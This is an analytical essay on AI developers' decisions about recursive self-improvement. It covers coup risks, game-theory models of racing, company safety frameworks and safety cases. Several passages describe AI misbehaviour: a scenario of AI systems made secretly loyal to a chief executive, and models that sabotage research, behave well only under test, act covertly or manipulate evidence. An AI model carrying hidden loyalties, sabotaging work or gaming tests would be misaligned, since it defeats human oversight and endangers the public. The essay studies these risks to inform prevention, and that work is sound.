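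The hardest step is turning a temporary lead into permanent power. If progress eventually levels off, followers on the same path will catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leader could use its lead to secure minerals, energy sites and patents, or to shape regulations in its favour. Davidson and colleagues add that it might sabotage its rivals. But mines and power stations take time to build, and favourable rules need a government's help. A company would find this much harder without a state's support.

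### What a few people could do with sole access

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If obedient AI systems did all these jobs, nobody would be left to refuse. As an example of refusal, Davidson and colleagues cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the American attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Another official carried out the order, but a refusal can alert everyone else to an abuse even when it doesn't stop it.

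Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which the chief executive of an AI company replaces the research staff with AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty to its successor, and eventually the armed forces buy systems that have it. Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that hiding such a loyalty in a prominent model would still be very difficult, partly because colleagues would notice the amount of technical work it took, a check that automating the research would remove.

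Success at alignment would not prevent this. As Davidson and colleagues point out, an obviously misaligned system would make a poor accomplice, while one that reliably follows its leader's instructions would make a good one. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems become better than the top human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons development.
2. A small group controls these systems while everyone else has much weaker ones.
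3. The systems can replace the people whose cooperation a takeover requires, including those who use force.
4. Nobody discovers the plan in time to stop it.

The premise about replacing people is the weakest. The most direct route requires robots or autonomous weapons that can do soldiers' work, and armed forces willing to rely on them. Davidson and colleagues reply that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, when these could keep other forces from intervening. They also describe a leader using AI to produce propaganda and find weaknesses in a constitution, which needs no robots but still depends on many people going along with it. They do not estimate how many leaders would attempt any of this.

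Governments can also restrict access to frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing unspecified national security concerns. The order shows that a government can decide who uses the most capable systems without waiting for a new law, though it was nothing like a secret seizure of power, since the dispute soon reached the press.

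### Why a rival state might act first

A country that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to act while it still can. Chan and colleagues, citing a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warn that rivals might take or threaten pre-emptive action if they thought one state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of missile defence. A nuclear-armed state with an effective defence could attack without fearing retaliation. If a leading power expected its rivals to develop one too, it might feel pressure to strike before it lost its advantage. They also discuss "Thucydides' Trap", in which a leading power goes to war to stop a rising one from overtaking it. They think this could happen if China clearly began to overtake the United States, and that China might have a similar motive if the United States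 pulled too far ahead.

Suppose a state values keeping its independence at 1 and losing it at 0. It thinks a strike on its rival has a 60% chance of preserving its independence, and it values the harm from the conflict at −0.3. Striking then has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the state will strike if it thinks waiting gives it less than a 30% chance of staying independent. The calculation depends on the state's beliefs about its rival, which may be wrong.

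Pre-emption makes sense only if the leader is close to a decisive advantage, the rival can see it coming, and striking early offers the rival better prospects than waiting. The decisive advantage is the most doubtful of these conditions. A country with nuclear missiles hidden in submarines can still retaliate, however good its rival's software is, unless that rival builds something that can find or stop the missiles. Building it would take factories and time, but might frighten other states into acting before it was finished. Chan and colleagues add that more capable AI could improve stability where defence has the advantage.

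### What delay would cost

A slower start would also do harm by delaying any cures that an intelligence explosion would have brought sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these could include advances that greatly lengthen healthy lives. They claim that faster progress would pose unusual challenges, not that it would be worse than progress at the usual rate. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark said that Anthropic and other companies would try to steer the technology towards areas where progress is very hard, such as cancer research. Even if they succeed, clinical trials would delay cures, just as they delay vaccines.

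Suppose an AI-designed treatment would save a million lives a year, and a six-month analysis delays it by six months. The delay would lead to 500,000 deaths. If the analysis lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people by more than 1 in 16,000, it saves more lives on average than are lost to the delay. For a disaster that would kill 80 million, the reduction would have to be more than 1 in 160. A useful analysis could plausibly achieve that, but the delay would save no lives if the analysis changed nobody's decision.

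This is a strong reason to keep the analysis short and to do it while other work continues. It is also a reason to look for benefits that do not depend on recursive self-improvement. A company could use its present models to search for new drugs while it decides whether to let them design their successors. The harm from waiting also depends on whether rivals wait too.

### What a developer could foresee

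Before building a self-improving system, a developer can test its models on biology and hacking, and compare how long its safety reviews take with how long it needs to build a successor. It can decide how large a jump in ability to allow before stopping to study the result. It can also list who could give the system secret instructions, and who would notice if they did.

An AI developer cannot control whether hospitals install software fixes, governments stock protective equipment, armies buy autonomous weapons or a foreign government feels threatened, but it can plan for these things. If hospitals typically take three months to install a fix, the developer should know that before it releases a model that can find software flaws in an afternoon. A foreign government's reaction is much harder to predict, since that government may misread the developer's progress or hide its own plans.

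The leaders of AI companies would normally commission the analysis of a self-improving system's consequences and decide who reads it, but Davidson and colleagues count these leaders among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. They are badly placed to judge whether they themselves could misuse the system, so outsiders would have to examine that question, with access to the models, the training data and the code.

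## Why developers might go ahead before the analysis is done

Many of the people who could commission or carry out such an analysis already think self-improving AI is dangerous. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom put the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, and four more had in the past. Those companies are increasingly prioritizing the automation of AI research.

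The interviews, held in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether companies would release models that could do this, how worried the researchers were about it compared with other AI risks, and what might help. Eighteen of the researchers worried that automated research would amplify every other danger, and 17 worried that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Six feared that whoever automated AI research first would gain lasting power over everyone else.

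They disagreed about how far the process would go. Sixteen doubted that growth would be explosive, so at least 11 must have held that doubt and still ranked automated research among the gravest risks. These views are consistent, since research can speed up other dangers without growing explosively itself. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Only two people clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement (RSI).

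The interviews show that serious researchers hold this view, some of them at AI companies, but the figure of 20 out of 25 can't be used to estimate how common it is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and those who accepted had probably thought about the subject more than most. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through contacts and recommendations. They also used Claude, which is made by one of the companies concerned, to sort the answers for their chart of how people ranked the risk.

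They also make it hard to argue that the companies haven't thought about it. Every participant from a leading company reported regular discussions of RSI at work, which their superiors encouraged. Field (2026) reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that by August 2026, 1,224 employees of such companies had signed a statement warning that the companies might be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement but continued their work.

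### What developers say

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their goals for self-improving AI and their progress towards them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning after their training ends, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. The start-up Recursive Superintelligence was founded to build self-improving AI. It raised more than $650 million within a few months to build a system that sets its own research questions, solves them and learns from each round, according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026).

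The reasons developers give are mostly about benefits. Richard Socher, a founder of Recursive, told Axios that correctly closing the loop on AI self-improvement could automate the scientific method and so help humanity. Anthropic expects "enormous good" in science and healthcare, but mentions a greater risk of losing control in the same passage. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that the company talks publicly about recursive self-improvement to give people a sense of what is coming.

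Jacob Coxon worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express fears in private that they tone down for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agrees with him in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

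Coxon left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That makes it harder to believe his warning was meant to advertise how powerful the product is, as sceptics often suspect of such warnings. But he could be sincere and wrong. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Coxon's resignation is weak evidence of how large the danger is, but fairly good evidence of what his colleagues believe. Hubinger's reply is better evidence of the puzzle, because he agrees with Coxon and still works there.

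A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He thought RSI must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". His other reason for wanting to slow down was the break-in at Hugging Face, and he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

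Amodei can see internal results that outsiders can't, but he also has an interest in his products seeming powerful. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has suggested that the top companies may want rules that would burden smaller competitors. However, AI-related shares fell after the calls to slow down, according to an explainer on TimesLIVE, which would be surprising if the calls were meant to promote the companies' products. None of this settles how dangerous recursive self-improvement is, or explains why people who warn about it do not finish the analysis first.

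### When two developers face the same choice

The usual explanation is competition. Many researchers describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off holding back but each party does better by going ahead. Some people at the FAR.AI event where Conitzer's working group met thought this description was wrong, so Conitzer used a two-player game to work out when it is right.

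Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). A developer that starts gains 1, which the other doesn't share. Each start also causes an expected harm of D to both developers, so if both start, each faces an expected harm of 2D. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

| | B starts | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − 2D, 1 − 2D | 1 − D, −D |
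| **A abstains** | −D, 1 − D | 0, 0 |

If B starts, A gets 1 − 2D by starting and −D by abstaining. If B abstains, A gets 1 − D by starting and 0 by abstaining. Either way, starting changes A's payoff by 1 − D, and the same holds for B, so each developer does better by starting whenever D is below 1. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2D, which is a loss when D is above one half. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when D is between one half and 1.

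Conitzer gives an example below that range, one inside it and one above it:

| D | Both start | Only A starts | Only B starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, −1/4 | −1/4, 3/4 | 0, 0 |
| 3/4 | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |
| 3/2 | −2, −2 | −1/2, −3/2 | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

If D is 1/4, both developers start and are glad they did. If D is 3/4, both start but wish neither had. If D is 3/2, starting hurts a developer more than it helps, even if its rival doesn't start, so neither has a reason to start.

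Most people at the event would have put D far above 3/2. If they are right and the risks add up like this, competition cannot explain why a well-informed developer would go ahead. A developer that did so would have to be mistaken about D or expect other people to suffer most of the harm.

The dilemma becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. Suppose five developers face the same choice and every start harms all five. Each still gains by starting when D is below 1, but if all five start, they all lose when D is above one fifth.

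### The flammable house

The risks may not add up. Perhaps RSI always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second start would then add no danger to the first, and the results change:

| | B starts | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − D, 1 − D | 1 − D, −D |
| **A abstains** | −D, 1 − D | 0, 0 |

When D is 3/2, as before, A gets −1/2 by starting, whether or not B starts. A gets 0 by abstaining if B abstains, but −3/2 if B starts, so A should do whatever B does. Whenever D is above 1, the two stable outcomes are that both developers abstain or that both start. In either case, neither can do better by changing course alone.

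Conitzer illustrates this with two tenants who share a house. The builder cut corners and may have used extremely flammable materials. Both tenants like candles, but if the house is flammable, a single lit candle will burn it down with everything they own. Neither would light one if they lived there alone. But if the other tenant is lighting candles anyway, going without them won't protect the house, so a tenant might as well enjoy candles too.

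It seems crazy for the tenants to end up like this when both could leave their candles in the drawer. The best explanation Conitzer can think of is habit. The tenants have always burned tiny candles that gave off little heat, and nothing happened. Then one day the shops sell only huge ones. These are much more dangerous, but each tenant still expects the other to light one as usual. AI companies have likewise grown used to everyone pressing ahead with less ambitious systems, and may expect the same with RSI.

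In this version, a developer that thinks its rival will start with probability p does better by starting if p is above 1 − 1/D. That threshold is one in three when D is 3/2, and 90% when D is 10. A developer that takes the danger seriously therefore needs to be very sure that its rival will start before it can use this argument, though a rival's public deadline for building an automated researcher could help to convince it.

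Learning D first also has no value if the rival is certain to start. Starting then beats abstaining by exactly 1, however large D is, so no finding about D could change the developer's decision. This may be the clearest reason for skipping an analysis, but it holds only if the developer believes that one developer starting is as dangerous as both starting.

Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between his two versions. If the second developer to start adds half as much harm as the first, there is a prisoner's dilemma when D is between two thirds and 1, and there are two stable outcomes when D is between 1 and 2. Above 2, each developer should abstain whatever its rival does. Both developers can end up worse off in either of the first two cases, but the remedies differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, each is tempted to break an agreement to abstain, so somebody has to enforce it. When there are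 two stable outcomes, it may be enough for each to trust that the other will abstain.

The game gives both players the same D and leaves out harm to anyone else, so a start that benefits both developers could still be terrible for everyone else. The players cannot negotiate, watch each other or wait a few months for more information. A rival's success neither benefits nor harms a player, apart from the shared risk. Conitzer points out that changing this payoff would not affect his argument, and each player's best choice does stay the same. But if one developer's gain were entirely the other's loss, the gains would cancel out when both started, leaving both with only the harm, however small D was. Companies that expect the winner to take the whole market are in a similar position.

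### Automation without a moment of decision

The game also assumes that somebody presses a button. Conitzer calls this a convenient abstraction, since there may never be a distinct decision unless people create one by drawing a clear line. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, argues in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that a kind of RSI has been going on for years.

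Developers may arrive at a self-improving system through a series of small steps, without ever making a decision that would prompt them to analyze the consequences first. A manager who lets agents run experiments overnight is deciding only about that night's experiments. Someone who then lets the agents choose the next day's experiments is adding a small convenience to a system that already works. Because each step differs little from the one before, asking for a six-month study before taking it might seem absurd.

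Developers can reasonably defend going ahead in small steps, because this lets people see what happens and correct it, which is how engineers usually make new technology safe. One researcher from a leading company told Field and colleagues that people wrongly imagine self-improvement as something that isn't happening now but that somebody will one day make work.

However, small steps help only if somebody periodically reviews their combined effect, and the incentives discourage this. A professor in the same interviews expected that once human involvement slows the research, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Companies could do this without anyone wanting a runaway process. Field notes that results might eventually improve when people stop checking the work, which would give every company a reason to stop checking.

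The participants disagreed about red lines, meaning thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A precise threshold, such as a test score, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", fits the danger better but nobody knows how to measure it. A line drawn too early could block useful work, and one drawn too late would be useless. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A company could follow this rule and still reach full automation, as long as someone approved each step.

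These are good objections to a single permanent line, but a developer without one can still set a point at which it has to decide whether to proceed. In November 2026, Amodei proposed speed limits on RSI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to improve the abilities of future models. This gives the company a regular date for that decision. In the same essay, Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

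Olle Häggström, who writes about AI risk, was almost at a loss for words at how little this was. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the comparison so that the driver slows only to 85. If a dangerous level of ability is six generations away, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add 84 days in total. The length of a wait matters less than the work done during it, because two weeks is enough to finish a short analysis that is already mostly done, while 90 days achieve nothing if everyone just waits.

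### When the most optimistic developer decides for everyone

Developers also disagree about how dangerous RSI is, and only one of them has to start it. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several parties can each take an action that affects everyone, the one that acts tends to be the one that most overestimates the action's value. The action may then happen even if most of the parties judged it correctly and nobody meant any harm.

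Suppose that starting is in fact a bad idea, and that each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is a good one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them starts is

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.41

or 41%. With ten developers it is 65%. Each developer is right nine times out of ten, and the group still does the wrong thing nearly half the time or more. If the five had to vote and go by the majority, three of them would have to be wrong at once, and the chance would drop to just under 1%.

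Even without greed or rivalry, developers can end up going ahead before the analysis is done simply because they decide separately. People who found companies to build self-improving AI are also unlikely to be representative of everyone who has considered building it. Interview participants mentioned that believers in the technology leave universities for the companies that build it.

Real developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their mistakes are not independent, and 41% is too high an estimate for that error rate. But shared mistakes also make a majority vote less useful, because if all five developers rely on the same wrong argument, the majority will be wrong too.

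A more serious objection is that the optimist may know something the others don't. Staff at the leading companies see unreleased models, and a former researcher at one of them told Field and colleagues that people there had seen earlier sceptics' arguments turn out to be false. Giving every developer a veto would only reverse the problem, because the most pessimistic one would decide for everyone. If starting were a good idea and each of the five developers had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, at least one would block it 41% of the time.

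This is a reason for developers to pool their judgements rather than always refuse to go ahead. A developer that is more optimistic than its peers can treat their reluctance as evidence that it may be wrong, and ask what they have seen that it hasn't. It can also show outsiders the information behind its confidence. If it cannot share that information, nobody else can tell whether its confidence is justified.

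### The benefits and who counts them

Many developers sincerely want the benefits they talk about. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. Someone who believes AI could do this will see every month of delay as lives lost, and delay does lead to deaths.

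But the developer's own benefits are different. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning stock market listings that could value them at trillions of dollars, based on models they had yet to build. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that researchers may think mainly about superintelligence, but the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so it now has to satisfy public shareholders too.

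A developer can underestimate D by counting everyone's gains but only its own losses. Suppose a company would gain 1 from starting and patients would gain 9, while the expected harm is 0.5 to the company and 50 to the world as a whole. If the company considers only itself, D is 0.5. If it adds the patients' gains but still counts only its own losses, D falls to 0.05 and starting looks like a moral duty. If it counts everyone's gains and losses, D is 5.

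The numbers are invented, and the true ratio might be well below 1 even if everyone is counted. A developer can find out only by estimating the harm as carefully as the cures. It is therefore strange to cite the benefits as a reason to skip the analysis, though they are an excellent reason to do it quickly.

### The belief that careful developers should lead

Another defence is that, because the race is dangerous, responsible people should win it. Amodei objects to thinking of AI as a gamble with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how people build it. If several companies and countries can build it, a developer that stays out leaves those choices to others. He wants Anthropic to start a "Race to the Top", in which it adopts safer practices and its rivals have to match them.

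He describes one way this works. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. There is public evidence of something similar. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same.

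Amodei concedes there is "a real tension" in this approach. A company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. A rival that sees Anthropic's models catching up or pulling away may copy its safety practices, but it may also start recursive self-improvement sooner. Only the first response makes the world safer, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

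Every developer can also think of itself as the careful one. Field recalls that OpenAI was founded partly to prevent any single actor from gaining a lead in AI that nobody else could close. A company that believes its rivals are reckless has a reason to hurry, and hurrying makes it look reckless to them. The belief that careful developers should lead can therefore produce much the same race as the pursuit of profit.

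The case for leading also assumes that a careful developer cannot delay. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in its June report that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did so too. It argued that a company stopping alone would only change who leads. Yet by the end of November it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for rivals to do the same. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January.

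Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives Amodei's estimate that a few months often separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. The company's six-week delay is shorter than those gaps, so it could probably take it without losing much ground. A year-long delay would use up those gaps, and a company that took one could well lose its influence over the others. The argument therefore has some force against a long pause by a single company, but very little against an analysis that takes weeks or runs while other work continues.

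Amodei still rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Outsiders would want to know what finding would make it stop, and the company would have to state that in a prior analysis.

### The belief that only building brings evidence

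Researchers may also think it is pointless to study systems that do not exist yet. Amodei makes this argument about the 2023 proposals to pause AI development. In his view, the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively, so using them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

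This is partly true. Nobody could have learned from a 2023 chatbot how 1,200 agents would behave on a shared message board. Better models can also make the time more productive. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and Amodei considers that scale typical of what AI tools now uncover across the industry. In 2023 the same work would have taken people far longer, if they had managed it at all.

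Some preparation does not depend on better models, though. Field argues that governments need technical ways to verify whether other countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI, and that these do not yet exist on any large scale. Engineers could have worked on them in 2023. Companies could also have decided who has the authority to stop a training run, which requires no AI.

If Amodei is right about current models, developers no longer need to start recursive self-improvement (RSI) to get their evidence. He calls these models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Developers could freeze a model, study how it behaves when it does parts of the research, and only then decide whether to give it more. The argument for learning by building supports taking one step and then stopping to study the result,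 but it doesn't support starting a process that takes many more steps by itself.

Some evidence would still be missing, because nobody can observe a long chain of successors without producing one, and short experiments may not show what happens later. A developer could argue that it has to start the process to understand it. But starting the process is not a useful experiment if the first chance to learn about a danger comes when it is too late to undo it.

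### Doubt that it will work

Finally, developers may skip the analysis because they don't expect RSI to succeed, and some experts share their doubts. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that systems based on large language models will never rival human intelligence, according to To Vima. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI before joining OpenAI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve. He sees checking as the main gap, because a system that cannot judge its own work may get stuck after the first round.

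Even enthusiasts are cautious about predicting when self-improving AI will arrive. Jeff Clune, another founder of Recursive, puts the chance at 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clark, who is more confident, told Axios there was a better than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

There is now stronger evidence that AI already speeds up AI development. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Unlike most earlier figures, this one came from outside the company, but it does not show that the gains compound.

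Doubt that RSI will succeed is a poor reason to skip the analysis. D is the ratio of expected harm to expected benefit, and both depend on RSI succeeding. A developer that halves its estimate of the chance of success must halve both, which leaves D unchanged. Doubt lowers D only if the harm depends on greater success than the benefits do. That is possible, because modest self-improvement might make a company rich without endangering anyone, whereas the worst outcomes would require much more capable systems. But a developer relying on this would need an analysis to explain why its own process will stop at the profitable stage.

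The doubt is also hard to reconcile with investors' decision to give Recursive more than $650 million. If a 50% chance of success within five years is high enough for them to bet on, it should be high enough for somebody to work out beforehand what would happen if it succeeds.

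## What is required today before a developer proceeds

None of California, New York and the European Union requires a developer to ask permission before it lets an AI system work on its successor. The main constraints are laws that mostly require AI companies to report what they are doing, and promises the companies have made in their own safety policies. Some of the resulting assessments are thorough, but they count as prior analysis only if the developer finishes them before the AI system starts that work.

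### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets out dangerous abilities a model might develop and what the company will do if a model develops one. All three frameworks include the ability to automate AI research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts the threshold as crossed in either of two cases. In one, Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the other, AI abilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest pace it has sustained without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

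Doubling the pace is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years of progress into one, so effective computing power would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive would probably not be enough, because doubling one input to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

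Anthropic's own experts assess the danger in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and what Anthropic will develop next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, see the report afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers create similar risks anyway.

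Anthropic can use a model internally before outsiders read about it. If the company determines that a model in internal use poses much greater risks from automated research than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its next Risk Report must then discuss whether the decision still seems reasonable. Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on that process.

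Once it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for problems. It also plans to test its models' alignment and have an outside expert review its reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company had already reached one of the associated goals in October by building an automated system to find ways round its safeguards against biological weapons.

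Anthropic also thinks every developer at this level should have to make a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, and that even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could not use them to cause a catastrophe. The argument should allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. This is close to what a prior analysis would contain, but Anthropic lists it as a recommendation for the industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone.

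### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, early company policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment and its pledge to pause development when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

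Anthropic argued, as it would again in June, that stopping alone would let less careful rivals lead, though it admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. It still commits to delaying development if it has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon catch up, and it aims to follow its recommendations when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

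Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to produce an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most immediate dangers from misaligned models and explaining how the company had dealt with them. Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule out crossing the threshold and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage.

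The new threshold was first tested in November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic first told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then told them on 10 November that it had met it. Anthropic based the 10 November statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that this and the 10 November statement can both be true.

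Even this warning, based on expected progress, may have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date.

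In the same prospectus, Anthropic conceded that it would be unsafe to let AI systems design their successors without supervision, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Few people would disagree, but it is difficult to decide how much supervision would be enough, and a threshold based on the pace of progress does not specify the amount.

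### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI set two levels for self-improvement in the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards.

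This promise to halt is stronger than anything in Anthropic's present policy, but the measure of pace would trigger it late. If OpenAI took three months to be sure that progress was running at five times the 2024 pace, it would by then have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. The other test, for a superhuman researcher, could trigger the halt sooner. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the break-in at Hugging Face, so these definitions may change.

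Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also has two thresholds. One is for models that have made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and the other is for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The company said it would review safety cases before releasing such models, and also before using them internally on a large scale, when a review can still prevent that use.

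At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the people who review safety are mostly insiders. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses models and reports to the company's leaders and a committee of the board. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review and approve the plan for responding when a model reaches an alert threshold. These reviewers know the systems well, but they work for a company that wants to proceed with the model.

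### What a safety case would have to argue

Engineers in other dangerous industries have long written safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to make the argument, so a lack of evidence counts against going ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to developing a model and using it internally. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run.

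A safety case for a bridge is about one bridge, whereas a self-improving system will have changed by the time anyone relies on the case. The developer therefore has to make an argument about successors that do not exist yet, or limit the run so that they cannot differ much from what it has tested. Suppose a company wants its model to choose experiments and train successors on the results for eight weeks. Its safety case would need to support at least five claims:

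1. The present model will not sabotage the work, or could not do so without somebody noticing.
2. The evaluator rejects faulty successors, including those that behave well only in tests.
3. No successor joins the research until it has passed tests that still work on a model of its ability.
4. The limits on computing power, network access and permissions would hold against the most capable successor the run could produce.
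5. Named people can stop the run, know which observations require it, and would lose nothing by doing so.

How the claims fit together matters as much as the evidence for each. If each of the five claims has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. Claims can also support each other, as independent arguments do, but the developer would have to rule out a shared flaw, which is hard if the same model helped to write the sandbox.

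Anthropic's August report comes fairly close to this form. Its argument rests on eight main claims, including that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. It also warns that models might recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale.

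One supporting argument is that Anthropic's experience with earlier models makes hidden misalignment unlikely. That experience is reasonable evidence about a model that people built in much the same way as the last one. It becomes weaker evidence with each successor in a self-improving process, as AI systems make more of the decisions and the models differ more from those people have studied. A safety case for such a process should therefore expire at a predefined point, for example when a successor scores above the range in which the developer has tested its safeguards.

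### The pauses of 2026, and the evaluators

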